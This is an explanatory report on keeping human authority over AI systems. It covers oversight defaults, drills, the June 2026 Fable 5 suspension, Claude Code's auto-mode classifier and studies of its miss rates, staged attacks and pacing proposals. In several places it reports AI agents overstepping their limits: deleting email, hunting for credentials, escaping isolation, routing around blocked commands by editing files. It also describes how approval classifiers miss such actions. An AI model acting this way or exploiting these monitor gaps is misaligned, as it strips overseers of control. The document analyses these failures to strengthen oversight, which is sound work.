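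D also tends to grow as the wait gets longer. Holding a software release over a weekend does little harm, but holding a security fix for a month may do a great deal. A sensible default can therefore have the system hold the action at first, then call a deputy, then take a limited, reversible step. If nobody responds to an intruder alert within five minutes, for example, the system might cut off one suspect account and leave any wider shutdown to a person.

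Any default for when the overseer doesn't respond also gives somebody a reason to prevent a response. If requests are approved by default, an attacker or a badly aligned agent gains by sending its request at three in the morning. An attacker can also exploit a default of refusal, shutting down a service by jamming the channel that carries approvals. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can become targets. It helps if the system making a request cannot choose when the request arrives or who receives it.

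Whoever sets the default decides what happens whenever nobody answers. Annett and Giordano observe that as machines become more autonomous, human authority moves from the moment of action to design and policy. The officer who set the default months earlier may have more influence over whether the ship fires than the commander on duty.

Defaults matter less when there are deputies, provided the order of succession is clear. Each deputy needs the same access and training as the first person, and everyone has to know how long to wait before the authority passes on. The decision should pass to the next person only when someone doesn't respond. If a refusal also passed it on, an agent could work its way down the list until somebody said yes. Only one person should have the authority to decide at a time. When Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on a hiring system, they found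 two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

### Records and rehearsals

A useful record covers the request, the evidence the person saw, their decision and when it took effect. It should also include requests that nobody answered, and the AI system should not be able to edit it. Outsiders can then look for patterns that no single decision would reveal. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure alone doesn't show whether the system was usually right or the officers had stopped checking. To find out, an auditor would need to know what the officers did when the system was wrong.

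Documents cannot show whether a human authority works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that auditors can check documentation or accuracy against set standards and thresholds, but that these methods do not easily extend to effective human oversight. A company can prove that it appointed an overseer and installed a button, but only a failure shows whether the overseer will notice it and press the button in time.

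Software called Threat Image Projection tests airport security screeners by inserting fake weapons and bombs into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. It then shows the screeners whether they caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions. An organisation could plant a few bad requests among the real ones and count how many of them its reviewers refuse.

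Planted cases test whether people are paying attention, but not whether they can stop the system. To test that, an organisation has to stop it, preferably on a quiet day. A drill might begin with a false alarm at night while the first person on the call list is on holiday. It would show whether the deputy still had a working password, how long the response took, and whether staff could carry on by hand. Drills cost money and interrupt work, which is presumably why organisations put them off, but a company that can't manage without its system for an hour in a drill will find it even harder to stop it in an emergency.

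### Who should hold the authority

Even with all ten parts in place, the wrong person could hold the authority. The main candidates for holding it are users, company leaders, governments and outside assessors.

Users know best what they want from an AI agent, so it makes sense for them to decide about their own files and money. But they often know little about the system, as Crane's experience with the web-domain key showed, and the harm may fall on other people if it goes wrong. When an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, for example, the applicants bear the harm. Crick argues that people subject to a decision need notice, reasons, a way to challenge it and redress. These rights limit what the user can do with the system, but they don't give the people affected control over it.

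Company leaders have the best information about a model and can withdraw it faster than anyone else, but they lose money by doing so. In June 2026 Anthropic had to judge how important a reported flaw in its flagship product was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaw narrow and said that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. That may well have been correct, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would be under pressure to reach that conclusion even if it were wrong.

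Governments have a public mandate and can bind every company at once. The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is the clearest example so far of a government stopping a model already in use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act lets the department send these letters privately about activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had mostly used them for computer chips bound for China and had never issued one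 this broad.

The order reversed the default. Until that Friday afternoon, people abroad could use the models unless the government objected. Afterwards, no foreign national could use them without a government licence, even inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The order stopped access within hours, but it went well beyond the decision behind it by cutting off American users too.

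The evidence was the weakest part. Anthropic said that the letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm, gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the suspected flaw only verbally. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders had only the company's side. Some suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Fortune (2026) reported that industry insiders and policy experts reacted with disbelief. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the concern extended beyond one firm.

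Outside assessors could supply some of the missing evidence. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

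Anthropic likened its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison describes their access better than their power. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can restrict the bank's business, whereas these assessors can only examine and publish, so the company's leaders or a government would still have to act on anything alarming they found. Even so, a government with an independent report would be better placed to decide than one relying on a disputed demonstration, and the public could judge whether the decision was reasonable.

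### Keeping the switch out of one pair of hands

Anyone who controls the switch alone can misuse it by stopping a system for bad reasons, such as hurting a rival, or by letting a dangerous one run because they profit from it. The usual remedy is to involve a second person, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge without knowing what the other concluded. Separate judgements take more effort but prevent the second person from deferring to the first.

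Requiring two people to agree makes a dangerous action harder to approve, but also harder to stop. Suppose each of two people, judging independently, recognises a dangerous action half the time. If both must approve the action beforehand, it goes ahead only when both miss the danger, which happens one time in four. If both must agree to halt an action already under way, they halt it only one time in four. A safer rule therefore requires several people to approve a dangerous action and lets any one of them stop it. Having more than one person helps less if they all rely on the same misleading evidence. To limit abuse, a stop by one person could lapse after a few days unless a second person or body confirmed it.

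Article 14 contains a rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. The exception covers some of the cases in which a mistaken match could most damage a person's freedom.

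Other checks apply to the institution that can switch off an AI model. The EDPS sets out six principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who assumes that overseers may be mistaken or self-interested. Organisations should justify their use of automated decisions. Overseers should serve limited terms, decide collectively and have narrow mandates. People should be able to challenge them in court, and the public should be able to see how oversight works, including the results of tests. Laux wrote these principles for the oversight of automated decisions, but most of them also make sense for a government with the power to switch off a model. The June order did badly on justification and transparency. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, the steps a company must take to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. It also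 warned that without broader safety rules, the department may only be able to send more private letters to individual companies.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would put such powers into law. According to Crick, it recommends prior approval for high-risk systems, an independent statutory oversight body, and compulsory evaluation of powerful models by the AI Security Institute, which would gain statutory powers. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline.

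## The case for setting limits in advance and letting machines enforce them

Most of the safeguards described so far assume that a person will judge an AI system's decisions while the system is running. Others argue that people should instead decide beforehand, through rules, permissions and design, and have machines enforce those decisions, because a hurried person adds little at the moment of action.

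### Choosing the risk before the battle

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. People can usually see an error and revisit the decision in traffic management or public services, but in combat they have little time and poor information, and they often cannot undo their actions.

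In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van in a combat zone, and the soldiers know little else. When a white van appears, they judge whether it might be carrying explosives by how it moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats, and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro disputes the usual conclusion that this judgement has to stay with people on the spot, arguing that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, that is a poor basis for a life-and-death decision.

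Any policy on white vans will sometimes let a real threat through and sometimes harm people who pose none, and reducing one error increases the other. Someone has to choose the balance by weighing the harms, as they would when choosing a default action. If a command considers striking a harmless van nine times as bad as missing an armed one, it should forbid strikes below 90 per cent certainty. If it considers them equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Sensors and models can help estimate the chance that the van is a threat, but how bad each error would be is a value judgement. Santoro wants military doctrine, rules of engagement and accountable leaders to settle that judgement beforehand. Otherwise each operator applies their own ratio, which probably changes with how frightened they are.

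People at the front watch only for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of engagements that drifts from what commanders expected, and step in if they find them. They do not second-guess individual targeting decisions. American policy permits this. Santoro notes that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every use.

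The essay gives no error rates for operators or machines making such decisions, so its case depends on its reasoning. Santoro answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that a single operator under extreme pressure would hardly do better in a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive data. That may be so, but if neither can judge the van, holding fire may be best, and the rules should require it. The argument also applies only to an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier who has just heard over the radio that a family left the village in a white van knows more. Human approval is worth keeping wherever that sort of information is likely to arrive and there is time to use it.

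### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands or changing files, and users approved nearly all of these requests. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic began making this mode the default for new sessions on 14 August.

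OpenAI released a counterpart for its Codex agent in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a safer default and explains that Codex keeps the same limits on files and network access as before. The only change is that a second agent, rather than a person, reviews requests to go beyond those limits.

Anthropic's documentation for auto mode sets out a fixed order, which has some exceptions:

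1. Rules written by the user or their organisation apply first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files in the project's own folder.
3. The classifier examines everything else before it runs, including commands to the operating system and requests to other sites.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route.

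After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand again. Users cannot change these limits. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run. An unattended job usually has nobody available to approve actions. Blocked actions still do not run, but the agent keeps working and no person learns of the block at the time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about only the actions the first has flagged. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised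 the share the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence the check. Schulman's leash, by contrast, relies on the system to explain its own actions honestly.

By default the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and switching off logs. It should also block an agent that responds to a login error by searching for other credentials. The agent at PocketOS did something close to this, but it was running in Cursor, another company's tool, which did not use this check. The classifier is also meant to interpret permission narrowly, so a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches that colleagues share.

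A user can lift many blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. The classifier should never approve certain other actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside site. To do these, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic advises organisations to write central "deny" rules for actions that must never happen. These rules act before the classifier, and nobody can override them.

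Relying on instructions given in conversation is risky. If a user says "don't push", meaning the agent should not upload its changes, the classifier enforces that limit too. But it rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit disappears if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction in much the same way when it began deleting her email.

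### Results from real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares automated and manual approval in real use. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, about the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

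The percentages describe flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic also did not assign sessions to the two modes at random, and careful engineers may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which collects accounts from Anthropic's customers, describes how Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. More can go wrong in such sessions, which might explain part of the gap. However, a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoided this problem and also favoured the automated check.

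Anthropic also hired Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of that drop came from attacks Anthropic had studied, and the company warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in real use.

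A third commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, measured how well agents resist instructions hidden in web pages and other material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests of its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. It still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already check every action carefully.

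Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates in harder conditions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the instructions left open the exact target, the reach of the action or the risk. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that the classifier does not examine edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed anything. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Of the actions it did examine, the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

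Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has also revised the classifier since the April test. Even so, the study's vague requests resemble the way people talk to assistants, and Anthropic's own analysis points to the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

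### Cases that nobody foresaw

A rule can fail because the same action can have different effects in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, where someone has changed the build instructions, it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

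To test this, they built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6 per cent when the same agent model ran with no approval step. They used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells.

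Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records what changed and passes a short report to a separate AI reviewer. If the reviewer flags a problem, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. When they used Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. Caper blocked only 2 per cent of the harmless twins.

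People can therefore write a limit in terms of consequences, such as "do not destroy the user's source code", and a machine can apply it to a trick nobody predicted. But the method depends on being able to undo the trial run. Nobody can take back an email or a payment once it has gone out, so Caper has to cut the network connection to prevent the program from sending one. A hostile program might also detect that it is in a trial and behave well until the trial ends.

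*Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) objects more broadly that rules written in advance suited institutions that had time to notice and correct problems, whereas AI agents can make thousands of decisions before anyone investigates. Each decision may be defensible on its own while the whole system drifts towards a result nobody wanted. Rohde still considers advance rules necessary, but proposes supplementing them with a "Governance Twin", a separate system that watches an AI system as it runs, detects drift and gives people a way to intervene. The paper reports no test of the idea.

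Rohde and Santoro both want people to watch for drift rather than approve each decision. They disagree about how much rules set in advance can accomplish. Santoro expects a well-designed system to handle most of the difficulty, while Rohde expects the rules to become outdated.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* partly supports Rohde. More capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". The company's main answer is to limit what an agent can reach, as well as supervising what it does. An agent with no key to the customer database and no other route to it cannot delete the records, however inventive it is. Someone still has to set that limit in advance, but they do not need to imagine every way the agent might misuse the key. But many useful agents need the key to do their job.

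### Shared flaws and the work of revision

Every user's classifier has the same instructions for interpreting actions and permissions, so an attack that gets past it at one company will probably work at many others with similar settings. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of the software first. Ten thousand people reviewing actions by hand will make many of the same mistakes, but some may notice an attack that the others miss and raise the alarm.

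A shared check is also easier to repair. After Apollo's tests, Anthropic could strengthen the check for all its users, but nobody could retrain ten thousand human reviewers at once. Whether a shared check is safer therefore depends partly on who finds its flaws first. Customers also reduce the danger by adding their own rules. According to Vorwerck, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

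Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. Anthropic's documentation lists prohibitions added in particular versions of Claude Code. One update stopped the agent from requesting the credentials of the cloud machine it runs on. A later one stopped it from posting links to public sharing sites when the web address contains the data. A permission can go out of date even if the rule stays the same. For example, a company may approve an online tool after careful checks, and the tool's owner may change what it does the following month.

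Anthropic's staff write most of these revisions, so the company now holds some of the authority that users once exercised by clicking "approve". Users can read the rules and add to them, but most will probably never look at them. A hospital or an army that relied on a supplier's check would need its own reviewer to examine each change before it took effect, and the right to refuse it.

### Whether an earlier decision is still authority

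A commander who sets a threshold in March and hears about a strike in June did not decide whether to allow that strike. Rohde makes a similar point about a chief executive who sets strategy while an AI system carries it out through thousands of unreviewed decisions. The executive still has the title, but Rohde calls the authority "nominal in practice".

Santoro replies that armed forces already work this way. Doctrine, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict all settle in advance how to balance competing risks, and AI systems make those decisions more formal. A general who forbids firing near a hospital has authority over every patrol in the area without being present. A machine that applies the order consistently may carry out the general's decision more faithfully than frightened soldiers would.

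The comparison is good, but it leaves out the soldier's own judgement. A soldier can see that an order makes no sense, hold fire and radio for instructions. A machine enforcing a rule can stop and ask only if its designers have provided for it. Auto mode brings the user back after repeated blocks, which helps when the rules are too strict or the agent keeps trying something dangerous. It cannot do the same after repeated harmful actions that the classifier has wrongly allowed, because the classifier did not detect them. People have to find those by checking the results, which is why Santoro's monitors at the front matter so much to the argument.

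Advance limits give people authority over a policy, and through it over individual actions. That authority remains real as long as they can see what the policy is doing and change it before the harm becomes serious. If a Claude Code user says "wait until I review before deploying", the limit stays in force until the user lifts it, provided the message is still in the record. The agent cannot lift it by deciding the condition has been met. But if an officer sets a threshold for strikes, then moves to another post, and nobody looks at the threshold again, it is hard to say who is exercising authority over the next strike. One remedy would be for such limits to expire unless a named person renews them.

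Another question is who should answer for a mistake. Santoro considers an air strike that hits a school by mistake. If a commander chose the target, the armed forces can hold that person to account. If an AI system chose it, Santoro would spread responsibility along the chain, from the engineers and procurement officers to the leaders who authorised its use. Military justice already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more blame than one who followed proper procedures and was wrong.

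This would require good records of who chose each threshold and who tested the system. It could also mean that nobody bears serious blame for a strike on a school, because everyone involved acted carefully and in good faith. Santoro's framework allows the same outcome when a soldier makes an honest mistake about a white van.

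## The case for slowing AI to a speed people can follow

People who set limits in advance can let AI systems run at full speed, because they have already made their decisions. Supporters of pacing would instead slow the systems down so that people can decide at the moment when it matters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI and political institutions to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. The hobbits want Treebeard, a sentient tree, to defend the forest from an army that is cutting it down, but Treebeard takes a day to say hello to another tree.

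### The five-second pause of May 2010

Financial markets had this problem before AI developers did, because computers were already trading faster than anyone could follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about twenty minutes. A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall of the E-Mini, a key contract for betting on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Staff at two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

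Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled investors when, at 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many. This time it set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The added volume made the program sell faster, even though few real buyers were left.

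The contract lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Pauses then contributed to a second crisis, this time in many individual shares. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the market. Many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Staff had to work out whether their data were wrong, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether the exchanges might cancel its trades, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Others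 went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only some of the shares. With so few buyers, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and others at as much as $100,000.

The exchange's pause worked better than the firms' pauses because it bound everyone who traded the contract there, so nobody could sell while a competitor waited. When a single firm stopped, the market carried on with one fewer buyer. Regulators wanted more pauses like the exchange's. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for standardised "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. In June the SEC approved a rule that stops trading in a share on every American market for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's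 *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Much of this carries over to AI agents. A short stop can break a loop in which machines react to one another, even if nobody decides anything during it. Five seconds is too short for people to decide much, but they had already made the important decision when they chose what would trigger the pause. The firms' experience also suggests that a wait should bind everyone who might gain by carrying on.

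Other features of the market have no equivalent in AI. An exchange can halt all trading on it, but AI developers work in several countries and no authority can stop them all. Exchanges can use price movements to decide when to pause, but there is no similarly clear, agreed measure of how dangerous a new AI model is. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator also cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices after the market closed, and few mistakes with advanced AI would be so easy to correct. The pause also didn't change the fund's program, which kept selling, and the market recovered because other buyers returned. If an AI agent has the wrong aim, a pause helps only if somebody uses it to discover the problem.

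### What fifty hours of waiting would do

A wait that is long enough for people to use also removes most of a machine's advantage in speed. Suppose a project takes a team of people 100 hours and an AI system one hour, so the AI is a hundred times as fast. A regulator then requires 50 hours of waiting in every project, whoever carries it out, so that outsiders can examine the plan. The team now needs 150 hours and the AI 51:

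150 / 51 ≈ 2.9

The AI's advantage has fallen from a hundredfold to about threefold. If people need H hours, the AI needs M hours and both must wait D hours, the advantage is

(H + D) / (M + D)

The first few hours of waiting make the biggest difference. A ten-hour wait cuts the AI system's advantage from a hundredfold to tenfold (110/11), while reducing it to twofold takes 98 hours (198/99). Waiting also lengthens the AI system's project far more than the team's. Under the 50-hour rule, the team's project takes 1.5 times as long and the AI's takes 51 times as long.

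The AI still finishes 99 hours before the team, but over a series of projects the rule greatly reduces how much people have to keep up with. In 1,000 hours, the AI finishes 19 projects with the wait instead of 1,000 without it, and people have 50 hours to look at each one.

The delay works only if the AI does one project at a time. A company that runs a thousand copies of the system can start a thousand projects together, and all of them will finish the waiting period after the same 50 hours. The regulator would therefore need a separate cap on how many projects run at once. Developers could also combine many steps into one large project to wait only once. Some actions, such as shutting out an intruder, would need an exemption because waiting would do harm.

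### Luuk's simulated search

An AI system that tests ideas no faster than anyone else could still have an advantage if it is better at choosing which ideas to test. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, models this case in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026).

In the model, a searcher tests ideas one by one. It picks the best idea available with probability β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is any good, its chance of picking a good one is

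β + (1 − β) × r

The more intelligent searcher's advantage is its own chance divided by that of the less intelligent one:

[β₁ + (1 − β₁) × r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂) × r]

Suppose that β is 0.9 for an advanced AI system and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and that one idea in ten is good, so r = 0.1. The AI's chance of a good pick is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The researcher's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The AI therefore finds good ideas 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, times as fast. If half of all ideas were good, the advantage would be only about 1.7, because guesses would succeed half the time. As good ideas become rarer, the advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

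The formula contains no delays, so Luuk adds them in a simulation. In the digital version, the searchers face 100 real ideas mixed with 900 worthless ones. They start with knowledge of a tenth of the real ones, and they can test some ideas only after confirming others. Each test takes one unit of time. On average, the less intelligent searcher needs 90.3 units to find everything it can and the more intelligent one needs 10.5, so it is 8.6 times as fast.

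Luuk then puts authorisation delays on the ten ideas that have the most other ideas depending on them. Testing one of these takes 20 units instead of one. The less intelligent searcher now needs 146 units and the more intelligent one 51.5, so the advantage falls from 8.6 to 2.8 times. The delays add about 56 units to the less intelligent searcher's time and 41 to the other's. As with the 50-hour wait, a similar delay matters far more to the faster searcher, which used to finish in about ten units. The more intelligent searcher also puts off the delayed ideas until it has run out of quick ones, so it has nothing else to do while it waits.

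The result assumes that no searcher can get round a delay or shorten a test, however intelligent it is, although Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. The simulation also has no rival searchers racing one another, and Luuk chose the values of β rather than measuring them in real systems. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of the argument, not as a model of AI systems in use.

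The most doubtful assumption is that nobody can get round the delay. OpenAI's test agents broke out of their isolation in July. In response to the worry that a superintelligent system will always find a flaw, Luuk points out that it would also need the access to exploit that flaw and would have to act before anyone responded. Luuk concedes that if it could always do so, restricting what AI systems can do would be futile and only alignment would be left.

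Purely digital work makes this much harder to prevent. In a laboratory, much of the delay comes from the physical work itself. Chemists have to make a compound before they can test it, and a clinical trial takes years. In a version of the simulation where each test takes 100 units, the intelligent searcher needs 979 units even without authorisation delays. Software has no such built-in delay. An agent can try thousands of variations of an attack in an afternoon, and an agent with the right key can rearrange a company's cloud servers at once, as happened at PocketOS.

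To support human authority, a delay must also give people enough time to review the action, however much it reduces the intelligent searcher's advantage. If a digital test takes one second, each of Luuk's authorisation delays lasts 20 seconds and the searcher finishes the whole search in under a minute. Its advantage would still fall to 2.8 times, but no person could have reviewed anything. Luuk also suggests putting "physics in the loop", which means making critical digital actions depend on something outside the computer, such as a physical key or the separate consent of several people.

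Luuk's argument supports delaying particular actions, but not slowing AI development as a whole. He argues that limiting a system's intelligence makes it less useful, and that another developer may build a more intelligent one anyway. He adds that if AI improves itself very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly enough for people to do so, restrictions on its actions will also work. But somebody has to design those restrictions, test them and install them in power stations, banks and hospitals before the more capable systems arrive. Supporters of pacing want more time for this kind of work.

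### Anthropic's delays

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", and that progress would "still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei announced the first specific delays.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model (the stage when the model learns from a vast body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that contain the trained model. No incident prompted the decision. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the AI frontier to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

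Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The wait is meant to prevent "full RSI" (full recursive self-improvement), in which AI models build their successors, which then build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding.

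When the 14-day wait ends, Anthropic can put the model to work without anyone's consent, so it matters who can object before then and on what evidence. At present, only Anthropic can extend the wait. Amodei's proposals for legislation would let the government use a defined administrative process to block a training run or the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Public officials would then have a chance to refuse during the wait.

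The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

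| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | None given |
| Wait of 14 days after each new model | AI research fully automated about 2 weeks later, nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI research fully automated about 2 months later, nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later (for 60 days) |

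The estimates in the last two rows assume that developers keep waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. They are very uncertain, as Lifland stresses. Both sets come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Delaying one part of AI development holds up the whole only if the other parts depend on it. A six-week delay to training achieves so little because Anthropic's researchers can spend those weeks improving the methods they will use. Similarly, Gould and Bostock attribute the modest effect of the waiting periods to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In the example of the 50-hour wait, by contrast, nobody could work on the project until the wait ended.

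Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might buy "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived, but 126 days is about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compares AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50, which he considered still too fast. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85, and argues that the driver ought to stop the car.

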